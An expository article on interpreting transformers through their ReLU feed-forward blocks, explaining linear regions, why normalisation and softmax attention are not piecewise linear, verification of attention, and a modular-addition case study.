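# Interpreting transformers through their ReLU feed-forward blocks while leaving softmax attention out

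## The two halves of a transformer layer, and what it means to leave one out

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, usually of text, and almost all of today's large language models are transformers. A transformer stacks many layers of the same design, each with two halves. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately.

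Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network computes and how. It can do this exactly for the feed-forward half of a transformer layer if that block uses the activation function ReLU. The block's effect on any given input is then a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, and anyone with the weights can write both down. Attention has no comparable description, because its weights come from exponentials of products of its inputs. Many studies therefore analyse only the feed-forward blocks and take attention's output for granted, hold it fixed or switch attention off. How much these studies can establish about a whole model depends on the mathematics of the layer.

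### From text to prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. Llama 3 70B, an open model, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and embeddings of 8,192 numbers each (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*). Many models also add a vector for the token's position. The result is the first value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every block adds its output.

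Write xₜ for the residual stream at position t, a vector of d numbers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the layer of a GPT-style model as two successive updates. For a layer with a single attention head, and with N for the normalisation step, the updates are:

mₜ = xₜ + Σⱼ aₜⱼ V N(xⱼ)

xₜ′ = mₜ + F(N(mₜ))

The first line is the attention block. The sum runs over positions j up to and including t because the model must not use later tokens. For each position j, the head computes an attention score, which is high when a query vector from position t matches a key vector from position j. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights aₜⱼ that sum to 1, called the attention pattern. The matrices that produce the queries and keys form the head's QK circuit. The matrix V, its OV circuit, determines what the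 head carries over from position j. A real layer runs many heads in parallel and adds their outputs. The second line is the feed-forward block F, which takes the vector at one position and returns a vector for the same position.

After the last layer, the model normalises xₜ once more, multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and applies a softmax to get probabilities for the next token. Each block changes the residual stream only by adding to it, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) emphasised this structure in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, since it lets an analyst study a single term of the sum separately.

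### Writing the feed-forward block down

ReLU is the function max(0, z), which passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU feed-forward block applies it between two linear maps:

y = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the block's input after normalisation. Each hidden neuron has one row of W₁, one entry of b₁ and one column of W₂. A neuron is on when its value before the ReLU is positive, and it then adds its column of W₂, multiplied by that value, to the output. Otherwise it is off and adds nothing.

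Let s(x) be the activation pattern, the list with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and let diag(s) be the square matrix with that list on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the given x, multiplying by diag(s) does the same job as the ReLU, so

y = W₂ diag(s) W₁ x + W₂ diag(s) b₁ + b₂

The same formula holds for every other input with the same pattern, so on that set the block is a single affine map, meaning a fixed matrix times the input plus a fixed vector. Each neuron contributes one linear inequality (its number is positive, or it is not), and the inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex set with flat sides. This set is called a linear region, and in other papers it is also called a polytope, tile or spline region. Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, review a decade of work that treats whole networks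 this way, as affine maps on separate regions that agree at the boundaries. They add that their analysis does not fully cover transformers, although transformers use such networks as building blocks.

The matrix W₂ diag(s) W₁ is a sum over the neurons that are on, where each contributes its column of W₂ times its row of W₁. Moving into a neighbouring region normally switches one neuron on or off, which adds or removes one term. Gaines and Bi (2026) proved in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that, for almost all choices of weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where d is the number of inputs, regardless of the network's width or depth.

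Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six conflicting definitions of "linear region" in the literature. Some authors count activation patterns, while others count the largest connected sets on which the function is affine. These counts can differ because two patterns may give the same affine map. For one network with six hidden neurons, the count is 7, 5, 4 or 3, depending on the definition. They also proved that exact counting is intractable in general under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer.

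### An example with seven regions

XOR, or exclusive or, takes two bits and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No affine map g can compute it. Every affine map satisfies g(0, 0) + g(1, 1) = g(1, 0) + g(0, 1), and for XOR the left side is 0 while the right side is 2. A block with two inputs, three neurons and one output can do it:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

At (0, 0) all three terms vanish. At (1, 0) and (0, 1) one of the first two terms equals 1 and the third is still 0, so f = 1. At (1, 1) the first two terms add up to 2 and the third takes 2 away. The neurons switch along the lines x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1, which cut the plane into seven regions:

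| Neurons on | Where | f in that region |
|---|---|---|
| none | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 1 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ |
| 2 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₂ |
| 1 and 2 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ + x₂ |
| 1 and 3 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − 2x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − 2x₁ − x₂ |
| 1, 2 and 3 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − x₂ |

Three neurons have eight conceivable on/off patterns, but only seven can occur here. Neuron 3 can't be on by itself, because that would require two numbers, neither of them positive, to add up to more than 1.

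The point (0.3, 0.4) lies inside the triangle formed by the three lines. Its pre-ReLU values are 0.3, 0.4 and −0.3, so the pattern is (1, 1, 0) and W₂ diag(s) W₁ is the row (1, 1). The map is x₁ + x₂, and the output is 0.7. At (0.8, 0.6) the pre-ReLU values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so all three neurons are on. Neuron 3 adds −2 times (1, 1) to the row, making it (−1, −1), and adds a constant of 2. The map is therefore 2 − x₁ − x₂, and the output is 0.6. Both formulas give 1 on the line between the two regions, where x₁ + x₂ = 1.

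There is a general formula for the number of regions. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes (flat boundaries with one dimension fewer than the space) create at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. Three lines in the plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) carried this theorem, which Zaslavsky published in 1975, over to networks with one hidden layer. As Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, state, the hyperplanes reach the maximum only in general position; in the plane, this means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet in a point. XOR itself shows the difference. The textbook network in the lecture slides of Cinar and Gaussier (2020), *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, has only two hidden neurons,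 and ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is one solution of that size. Its two lines are parallel, so it has three regions where two crossing lines would make four.

When neurons outnumber inputs, some patterns cannot occur, and in large blocks only a tiny fraction can. A blog post by the trading firm Jane Street illustrates this with eight neurons in the plane, which allow 37 of 256 conceivable patterns. A ReLU block with the dimensions of those in GPT-2 Small, the smallest of a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 inputs and 3,072 neurons. For a block of this size, the formula gives a maximum number of possible patterns with about 750 digits, while the number of conceivable patterns has 925 digits. There are too many regions to list, but one pass through the block is enough to find the pattern for any single input and write down the map.

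### What normalisation changes

A stack of ReLU blocks connected only by additions would still be piecewise linear. Transformers normalise the input to each block, which breaks this property even without attention.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and shift. RMSNorm, which replaces it in many current models, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that one can fold the subtraction, gain and shift into neighbouring weight matrices. The division has to remain a separate step because the divisor depends on the input.

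Without its gain, RMSNorm is N(x) = √d x/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. For d = 2 and input (t, 1), the first entry of the result is √2 t/√(t² + 1), which equals 0 at t = 0, 1 at t = 1 and about 1.26 at t = 2. No stretch of this curve is straight, so no partition of the residual stream, however fine, makes RMSNorm affine on each piece. Layer normalisation also applies a transformation that changes with the input. *SKI to go Faster* (2023) misses this in a lemma, which claims that layer normalisation preserves piecewise linearity because it applies the same affine transformation to each node in a layer. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024) proves that a stack of purely linear layers becomes a nonlinear network when layer normalisation is placed between them.

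The block is still exactly piecewise linear in the normalised vector, so the formula with diag(s) holds as long as x means that vector. *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* (2026) notes in one of its proofs that every nonzero output of RMSNorm has squared length d. Only the parts of the linear regions that lie on a sphere of radius √d therefore matter. If x instead means the residual vector, a neuron with weight row w and bias b switches on or off where √d w·x + b‖x‖ = 0. Multiplying x by a positive number does not change the sign of the left side, so the activation pattern depends only on the direction of the residual vector, ignoring the tiny constant that implementations add to the divisor. A neuron's boundary is a flat hyperplane through the origin if its bias is zero, and a curved cone otherwise.

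Derivatives need more care. Doubling the residual vector leaves the block's output unchanged, whereas a fixed matrix would double the linear part. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the block's outputs with respect to the residual stream, is

(√d/‖x‖) W₂ diag(s) W₁ (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

and its last factor removes any change along x itself.

Most researchers treat the divisor as a constant, fixed at its value on the given prompt, which makes normalisation an affine map. Baroni and colleagues measured the error this introduces in one common calculation, the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small on the score of the correct next token. They estimated each effect with the divisor frozen, then subtracted the head's output and recomputed the normalisation to get the true effect. The average gap between the two was 49% of the average effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to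 66%. This figure concerns attention heads and the final normalisation step, so it does not transfer to feed-forward blocks, but an error that large is a reason to check the approximation wherever it is used.

Training can also remove the division. In the same work, the team replaced it with a fixed constant, one normalisation step at a time, while fine-tuning the GPT-2 models. Cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by only about 0.03 for the largest, GPT-2 XL. But on one dataset, a very small share of the sequences drove the average loss up to 130, against 2.4 for the original model. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) also reports small losses when the internal normalisation steps are gradually turned into fixed rescalings, but describes removing the final step as more fragile.

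### Why start with the feed-forward half

The usual argument for leaving attention out is that the feed-forward block is larger. In a standard attention block, the query, key, value and output matrices each have d × d entries across all heads, or 4d² in total. A feed-forward block with 4d hidden neurons has two matrices of 4d × d entries, or 8d² in total. It therefore holds two thirds of the layer's weights, which in GPT-2 Small is 4.7 million against attention's 2.4 million. The gated blocks in many current models have three matrices, but their hidden width is often 8d/3, which again gives 8d² in total.

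The feed-forward blocks' share of the weights measures how much there is to explain, not how much of the model's behaviour the blocks produce. Elhage and colleagues studied models that consist of attention alone, and conceded that this work leaves two thirds of a normal model's parameters untouched. They expected the true coverage to be lower than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with the feed-forward blocks. An account of the feed-forward blocks alone likewise covers less than two thirds of the model in any useful sense, because these blocks operate on vectors that attention has already altered.

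Leaving attention out also makes it easier to prove properties of what remains. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) lists affine maps, comparisons and piecewise-linear activations among the operations that automated solvers can readily express and check. A ReLU block needs only these. Standard attention also multiplies variables together, which is much harder for solvers to handle.

### What feed-forward blocks cannot do

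Without its attention blocks, a transformer's prediction at position t depends only on the token at position t and possibly on t itself.

The proof is by induction on the number of layers. Before the first layer, xₜ is the token's embedding plus, in some models, a position vector, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds after some number of layers. The next layer computes xₜ + F(N(xₜ)). F and normalisation both act on one position at a time, as the layer definition in *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) makes explicit, so the new vector still depends only on the token and its position. The final normalisation and the unembedding also act on one position at a time, so the same is true of the output. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) makes the same division in its formal definition of a transformer, in which piecewise linear functions modify single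 vectors and only attention combines several.

A transformer without its attention blocks would give identical predictions after "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", provided the two prompts have the same number of tokens. It can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues describe this for a model with no layers, which does best by reproducing two-token statistics such as "Obama" after "Barack". Feed-forward layers can improve the fit to these statistics and let the model adjust them by position. Rotary position encodings act inside the attention block, so models that use them also lose position information when attention is removed.

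The XOR block has the same limit. It works if both bits are in the vector at one position. If one bit is at position 3 and the other at position 7, no feed-forward block can combine them until an attention head copies one to the other's position. So any finding about a feed-forward block in an intact model describes what happens to a vector once it reaches that block.

### Ways of leaving attention out

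Few researchers delete attention outright. The mildest alternative is to take its output as given. The researcher runs the unmodified model, records the vector mₜ that reaches the feed-forward block, and starts the analysis there. Statements about the block can be exact, but the analysis doesn't explain how the model produced mₜ.

Others fix attention by design. If the weights aₜⱼ are constants, for instance the same weight for every position, then attention is a linear map on every prompt, and a ReLU model without normalisation is piecewise linear from end to end. Nobody uses such a model in practice. Somani instead replaced attention heads in a network the size of GPT-2 Small with short programs that select positions from the tokens and their order, so the weights are constant for any one prompt. This made it possible to prove that a small circuit containing one feed-forward block picks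 the correct closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. Somani stresses that the proof applies to the rebuilt network, not the original.

Freezing the attention patterns keeps the model's original weights but ties the analysis to one prompt, because a different prompt would have produced different patterns. The researcher runs the model once, records every attention pattern, and holds the patterns at those values, which turns each head into a linear map. Elhage and colleagues did this in attention-only models to measure how much chains of heads contribute to the predictions. The method cannot explain why the model produced those patterns.

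The most drastic option is to cut the links between tokens. Setting an attention score to minus infinity before the softmax makes the weight zero, which is also how models normally prevent earlier positions from attending to later tokens. If a researcher does this for every pair of different positions from some layer onward, each position is processed independently from that layer on. The induction above then applies, starting from the vector at the cut instead of the embedding. That vector may still hold a good deal of context from earlier layers, so researchers can use the cut to test how much a single hidden state contains.

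## Why softmax attention is not piecewise linear

Researchers who fix attention's weights, freeze them or cut the links between tokens all avoid the same calculation. For the query at position t, a head computes

sₜⱼ = xₜᵀ M xⱼ

aₜⱼ = exp(sₜⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sₜₗ)

output = Σⱼ aₜⱼ V xⱼ

In these formulas, x is the vector after normalisation. The matrix M combines the head's query and key weights and includes the usual division by the square root of the number of entries in a key vector.

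A softmax attention head exponentiates the scores, multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and divides by a sum over every position. Any one of these operations would be enough to keep the head from being piecewise linear.

### The exponential

Take a head that attends to two positions with values 1 and 0, and let z be the first score minus the second. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the first exponential gives

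output = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This is the logistic function, which equals 0.5 at z = 0, 0.881 at z = 2 and 0.982 at z = 4. If it were affine between 0 and 4, its value at z = 2 would be the average of its values at the ends, which is 0.741.

This test rules out a single affine map between 0 and 4, but a piecewise-linear function could fail it too. The derivatives of the logistic function f rule out piecewise linearity. Its slope is f(1 − f), which changes at the rate f(1 − f)(1 − 2f). That rate is zero only at z = 0, where f = 1/2. The slope therefore changes within every interval, however short, so f is not affine on any interval.

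Adding more keys does not make the attention weights piecewise linear. If one score s varies while the others stay fixed, and C is the sum of the exponentials of the other scores, the position with score s has weight exp(s)/(exp(s) + C). This is the same logistic curve, shifted sideways by log C.

### The multiplication

Suppose the head applied ReLU to each score instead of softmax:

output = Σⱼ ReLU(xₜᵀ M xⱼ) V xⱼ

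Replacing softmax with ReLU removes the exponential and the division, but the head is still not piecewise linear. *Attention Is a Smoothed Cubic Spline* (Lai, Lim and Liu, 2024) proves that such a head is a cubic spline, meaning a continuous function whose pieces are polynomials of degree at most 3. In the proof, queries, keys and values each have degree 1 in the input. A score multiplies a query by a key, so it has degree 2, and ReLU either keeps it or replaces it with zero. Multiplying by the value brings the degree to 3.

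For example, suppose a head takes a single number x as input and the position attends only to itself, with query x, key x − 1 and value x. The output is ReLU(x(x − 1)) x, which is zero between 0 and 1 and equals x³ − x² everywhere else. At x = 2, 3 and 4 it is 4, 18 and 48, whereas a linear function through the first and last of these values would give 26 at x = 3. The boundaries between pieces are also generally curved rather than flat, because they lie where a score crosses zero, and xₜᵀ M xⱼ = 0 is a quadratic equation.

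Depth makes this worse because composing two splines multiplies their degrees. A stack of ReLU feed-forward blocks keeps degree 1 at any depth, while t layers with ReLU attention can reach degree 3ᵗ, which is 531,441 for the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. Lai and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their model because it does not fit the framework. Despite their paper's title, they do not claim that softmax is a natural smooth substitute for ReLU. Their theorem gives the exact form of a ReLU attention head, but not of the softmax heads in use.

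The degree drops when some factors stay constant. If only the query varies, each term is ReLU(q·kⱼ) times a fixed value, and the head is piecewise linear in the query. If the query stays constant while keys and values vary, the pieces are quadratic. If the whole attention pattern stays constant, as when a researcher freezes it, the head is linear.

*The Topos of Transformer Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2024) describes the same contrast as two kinds of selection. A ReLU network selects from a finite set of maps, one for each activation pattern. An attention head computes the coefficients of its map from the input, and these coefficients vary continuously, so nobody can list the possible maps in advance, even in principle.

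### The normalisation

Softmax also divides by a sum over all positions, so each weight depends on every score. Suppose three positions have equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.33. If the third score rises by 2, the first two weights fall to 0.11, although their own scores haven't changed. In general, the derivative of weight aⱼ with respect to another position's score sₗ is −aⱼaₗ, which is never zero.

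Each neuron in a ReLU block sets its own boundary, whereas no weight in a softmax head depends on its own score alone.

Even without the exponential, the division in softmax would keep the attention weights from being piecewise linear. If a head with two positions normalises ReLU scores of s and 1, the first weight is s/(s + 1) for positive s. This gives 0.5, 0.667 and 0.75 at s = 1, 2 and 3, whereas a weight that was linear over that range would be 0.625 at s = 2. The division in RMSNorm also prevents piecewise linearity.

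Replacing softmax with sparsemax would not make an attention head piecewise linear in its inputs, because the head would still multiply queries by keys and weights by values. Sparsemax chooses the nonnegative weights summing to 1 that are closest to the scores, which makes only the step from scores to weights piecewise linear.

### Lowering the temperature to zero

The main attempt to recover linear regions for attention divides every score by a temperature τ before taking the exponential, and starts from the limit as τ approaches 0. Ordinary attention has τ = 1. As τ falls, the weight concentrates on the highest score. In the two-position head, a score difference of 2 gives the first position a weight of 0.881 at τ = 1, 0.982 at τ = 0.5, and all but about two billionths of the weight at τ = 0.1. In the limit, the head copies the value from the highest-scoring position.

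Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, analyse this limit with tropical geometry, the study of functions that combine maxima and sums. They hold the keys k₁, …, k_N fixed and vary the query q. A query selects key j when q·kⱼ is at least as large as q·kₗ for every other key l. The boundary between two keys is the flat set where q·(kⱼ − kₗ) = 0, so the queries that select a given key form a convex cell with flat sides.

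Su and Liu prove that these cells form a power diagram. A power diagram starts from a set of points, known as sites, each with a number attached as its weight. The power distance from q to a site c with weight w is ‖q − c‖² − w, and each site's cell contains the points for which its power distance is the smallest. If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary Voronoi diagram, which assigns each point to the nearest site. For attention, the sites are the keys and the weights are their squared lengths:

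‖q − kⱼ‖² − ‖kⱼ‖² = ‖q‖² − 2 q·kⱼ

The term ‖q‖² is the same for every key, so the key with the smallest power distance has the largest dot product.

The weights can leave a key without a cell. With three keys on a line at 1, 2 and 3, any positive query has its largest product with the key at 3, and any negative query with the key at 1. These two cells meet at 0, and the key at 2 has no cell. An ordinary Voronoi diagram would give each key a cell, with boundaries at 1.5 and 2.5.

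If the values are also fixed, the head's output is constant on each cell and jumps at the boundaries, whereas a ReLU block's output is continuous. Su and Liu also construct a continuous piecewise-linear variant, but its values change with the temperature, and they present it as an algebraic device, not as the value matrix of a standard transformer.

### Counting regions in the limit

On each cell, the attention half of a layer adds a constant to the residual stream, which is an affine map, and a ReLU feed-forward block can follow it without spoiling the structure. This lets Su and Liu count affine regions for a whole stack of layers. As the context grows and everything else stays the same, the largest possible number of regions grows in the order of

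N^(min(H, d − 1) · L)

Here N is the number of keys in the context (not the normalisation step), H is the number of heads per layer, d is the length of the residual vector and L is the number of layers. A single head has at most N cells, one for each key. Each of the H heads has its own winning key, so there are up to N^H combinations.

That exponent is at most d − 1. All the boundaries of the heads' cells pass through the origin, so the winners depend only on the vector's direction, which has d − 1 degrees of freedom. Each further layer can subdivide every existing region by the same factor, so L layers multiply the exponent by L. The feed-forward blocks also cut the regions, but the number of their cuts does not depend on N, so they change only the constant factor.

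Su and Liu construct weights that reach this growth rate, so the exponent cannot be any lower. A network with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, 12 heads and a residual vector of 768 numbers, which gives an exponent of 144. Doubling the context multiplies the upper bound by 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

The formula covers the worst case over all possible weights and does not estimate how many regions a trained network has. It also makes strong assumptions: the keys stay fixed in every layer, only one position's vector varies, and the network has no normalisation. The upper bound further assumes that no boundary of a later layer contains an entire region of the earlier ones.

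### What carries over to real softmax

In ordinary attention, as in the limiting case, the position with the highest score has the largest weight. This holds at every temperature because the exponential preserves the order of the scores and all the weights share one denominator.

The output is also close to that of the limiting case when the winner has a clear lead. Suppose key i's score exceeds every other score by at least δ. Each of the other weights is then at most exp(−δ/τ). The output differs from the winning value vᵢ by the sum of aⱼ(vⱼ − vᵢ) over the other positions, so the error is at most

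D (N − 1) exp(−δ/τ)

where D is the largest distance between vᵢ and any other value. The error shrinks exponentially with distance from the boundary. In the two-position head with a lead of 4, the bound is 0.0183 and the actual error is 0.0180. Su and Liu prove a similar bound for the derivative of the output with respect to the query, so a head deep inside a cell barely responds to small changes in the query.

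The factor N − 1 matters in long contexts. If 1,000 other keys all score 4 below the top key, the top key's weight at τ = 1 is e⁴/(e⁴ + 1,000), or about 0.05. The top key is the same at τ = 1 and in the limit, but at τ = 1 the other keys contribute about 95% of the mixture. With 1,000 other keys, the bound guarantees an error below 1% of D only when the top key leads by at least about 11.5. The limit is therefore a good description of heads that focus on one position but a poor one of heads that average over many.

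Su and Liu's counts of linear regions apply only to the zero-temperature limit. They state that their theorem does not make the real map piecewise affine, because at every positive temperature the output is generally non-affine on every open set.

### Boundaries that bend

Holding the keys fixed is partly realistic. If a researcher changes only the vector at the last position, the keys and values at all earlier positions stay the same in every layer, because no position attends to later ones. But the last position also attends to itself, and its own key changes along with its query.

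This one moving key is enough to bend the boundaries. Ignore normalisation, as Su and Liu do, and let M be the identity matrix. Suppose the last position has the vector x and there is one earlier position with the vector c. The last position attends to itself if x·x > x·c, which is the same condition as

‖x − c/2‖ > ‖c‖/2

In the plane, the boundary is a circle through the origin and c, so the regions cannot be cells of a power diagram, which have straight edges. For c = (2, 0), the circle has radius 1 and centre (1, 0). The last position attends to the earlier one if it is at (1, 0.5), inside the circle, and to itself if it is at (1, 1.5), outside the circle.

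When the other tokens vary too, every comparison between two scores has the form xₜᵀ M (xⱼ − xₗ) > 0, where both xₜ and xⱼ − xₗ change with the input. Su and Liu note that the routing conditions are then generally quadratic, and that the cells they found in query space do not give a fixed partition of the space of whole sequences.

For generic weights, the possibilities without softmax are:

| What varies | ReLU in place of softmax | Highest score takes all |
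|---|---|---|
| The query | Linear pieces, flat boundaries | Constant pieces, flat boundaries |
| The keys and values | Quadratic pieces, flat boundaries | Linear pieces, flat boundaries |
| Query, keys and values | Cubic pieces, curved boundaries | Linear pieces, curved boundaries |

Softmax attention at an ordinary temperature has no affine pieces in any of the three rows. Giving all the attention weight to the highest score comes closest to a ReLU block, but the output jumps between pieces, and the regions have flat sides only if some of the inputs are held fixed.

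### How verifiers treat the two halves

The difference causes practical difficulties in formal verification. A verifier tries to prove that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in some set, such as all images that differ slightly from a particular photograph.

For a ReLU network, a finite procedure gives the exact answer. The verifier computes a range for each neuron's pre-ReLU value. If the range lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is on or off throughout the set. If the range includes both signs, the verifier can split the set into a part where the neuron is on and a part where it is off, and the neuron is linear on each part. The procedure ends because there are only finitely many neurons to split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that current verifiers begin with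 linear bounds that are quick to compute and split neurons only when those bounds are too loose to prove the property. The number of cases can double with every split, and the exact problem is NP-complete, so the method can still fail on large networks.

Softmax does not become linear on smaller intervals, however often they are split, so a verifier has to enclose the curve between simpler functions, usually straight lines. Between z = 0 and z = 4, the logistic function rises up to 0.141 above the straight line through its end points. Splitting the interval at 2 reduces the largest gap to 0.041 on the left and 0.022 on the right. More splits shrink the gaps further but never close them. The resulting bounds are valid but may be too loose to prove a property that holds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), which encloses the matrix products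 and the softmax in this way, describes transformer verification as still at "a very early stage".

Part of the looseness is avoidable. A verifier often knows only an interval for each score and needs the smallest value that a weighted sum of the softmax outputs can take. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) proves that this minimum occurs with each score at either the lower or upper end of its interval. If y is the exponential of one score and the other scores are held constant, the sum has the form (cy + A)/(y + B), where c, A and B are constants. This either never rises or never falls as y grows, so moving the score to one of its ends never raises the sum. With K positions, that leaves 2ᴷ combinations. Sorting the coefficients reduces these to K + 1, because the scores at their upper ends can always be those with the smallest coefficients. No method that knows only the intervals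 can give a tighter bound.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested this method on small attention models that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.03. They compared it with CROWN, a widely used verifier that passes linear bounds through the network. In models with 16 tokens, CROWN proved robustness for 20.3% of correctly classified images, and this method did so for 77.8%. In models with 49 tokens, the shares were 46.5% and 92.5%.

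The gains were smaller for a complete layer with a feed-forward block. On images of clothing, with changes of up to 0.02, combining the two methods raised the certified share from 5.6% to 14.0% of all test images. The model classified 70.8% of the unaltered images correctly, so most of its correct answers remained uncertified. These models had one layer and no layer normalisation, which makes them much simpler than a language model.

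Rezazadeh and Davoodi trace some of the remaining looseness to the intervals themselves, which treat the scores as independent of one another and of the values. In a real head, all the scores share a query. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that this sharing, and not the softmax, makes the exact problem hard. Let hⱼ be the value at position j, read along the direction of interest. The head's output exceeds a threshold λ exactly when

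Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) (hⱼ − λ) > 0

If the query is fixed, each term depends on a single token. A verifier can maximise the terms one by one and then search for the largest λ that the output can reach, which takes polynomial time for common input sets such as boxes. If the query varies too, it appears in every term, so the terms can no longer be maximised separately. Ataei proves that the problem is then NP-hard when both the query and the other token range over boxes, even with only these two tokens and constant values. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the maximum to within 1/200 of the output's range, even for heads whose score varies by at most 2.

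Exact verification is therefore hard for both halves in the worst case. The exponential, which rules out linear regions, is manageable here, but the product of query and key is not. Ataei's bounds are tighter than CROWN's on every head of GPT-2 Small, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. They apply to one head at a time and to changes made directly to the normalised vectors, so they give no guarantee about the model's predictions.

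### Approximating piecewise-linear functions

Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026) prove in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* that, for any continuous piecewise-linear function of a token sequence, any bounded set of inputs and any tolerance, some transformer stays within that tolerance of the function on the set. This theorem is easy to mistake for a proof that softmax attention is piecewise linear.

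Their construction uses attention to compute maxima. If a head's scores are λ times the numbers it averages, the average approaches the largest number as λ grows. For the numbers 1 and 3, the average is 2.76 at λ = 1 and 2.9999 at λ = 5. Maxima are enough to build any continuous piecewise-linear function, because every such function is the difference of two maxima of affine maps. The feed-forward blocks compute the affine maps. The construction matches the target function exactly if all the weight goes to the highest score. With softmax the match is approximate, and λ has to grow in proportion to one over the tolerance.

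Gu and colleagues state that transformers are not piecewise linear. A transformer can closely approximate a piecewise linear function without being one, just as a parabola can stay close to a straight line over a short distance without containing a straight segment. Their result that the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth therefore refers to the regions of the functions that transformers approximate. They credit an architecture with a given number of regions if it can come arbitrarily close to a function that has that many.

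The theorem also says little about cost for any particular function. For R regions and T tokens of n numbers each, it guarantees a network with

3 ⌈(R^(2nT + 1) − 1) / (T − 1)⌉

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. For the XOR function with seven regions, with its two inputs in separate tokens, this comes to 50,418 layers. A single layer without normalisation can do it, with a head that averages the two positions and a block of three neurons.

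Two functions can be close in value but have very different slopes. The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of x, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. Su and Liu bound the derivatives of softmax attention separately for this reason. Interpretability researchers often use a component's Jacobian to find out which inputs drive its output. A piecewise-linear approximation of a softmax head could match the head's outputs closely and still have the wrong Jacobian.

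## A small transformer with constant attention that adds numbers modulo 59

A model whose attention weights are constant throughout training avoids all these problems. Its ReLU block performs all the nonlinear computation, so an interpretation that leaves attention out loses nothing. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers of this kind to add modulo 59, then worked out how the ReLU block produces the answer. Adding modulo 59 means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

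### The model

The input has three tokens: the numbers a and b, and an equals sign. The model has one layer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, a residual stream with 128 dimensions, and no normalisation. At the equals sign, every head gives a and b a weight of 1/2 each. The model then outputs a score for each of the 59 possible answers c. There are 59² = 3,481 possible inputs. After training on 80% of them, each model answered all 3,481 correctly.

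In most of the models, the path that bypasses the ReLU block accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the scores. Without it, the score is

score(a, b, c) ≈ Σᵢ qᵢ(c) ReLU(½ pᵢ(a) + ½ pᵢ(b))

Here pᵢ(a) is what the number a contributes to neuron i through the attention heads, and qᵢ(c) is the neuron's effect on the score for answer c. The same function pᵢ applies to both numbers because the heads treat them identically.

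A list of the block's affine maps would explain little, because it could have up to 3,481 entries, as many as the addition table. Larger inputs make the problem worse. In another small transformer, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counted 67,313 patterns in one block and 145,834 in the next. A useful explanation has to describe what the maps have in common.

### The clock and the pizza

Earlier researchers had explained most of the model except the ReLU block. They found that these networks place numbers on circles. The embedding of the number a contains the point (cos ka, sin ka), where k = 2πf/59 and f is a whole number called the frequency. A clock face is the same arrangement with 12 in place of 59 and f = 1. A trained model uses several circles, each with its own frequency.

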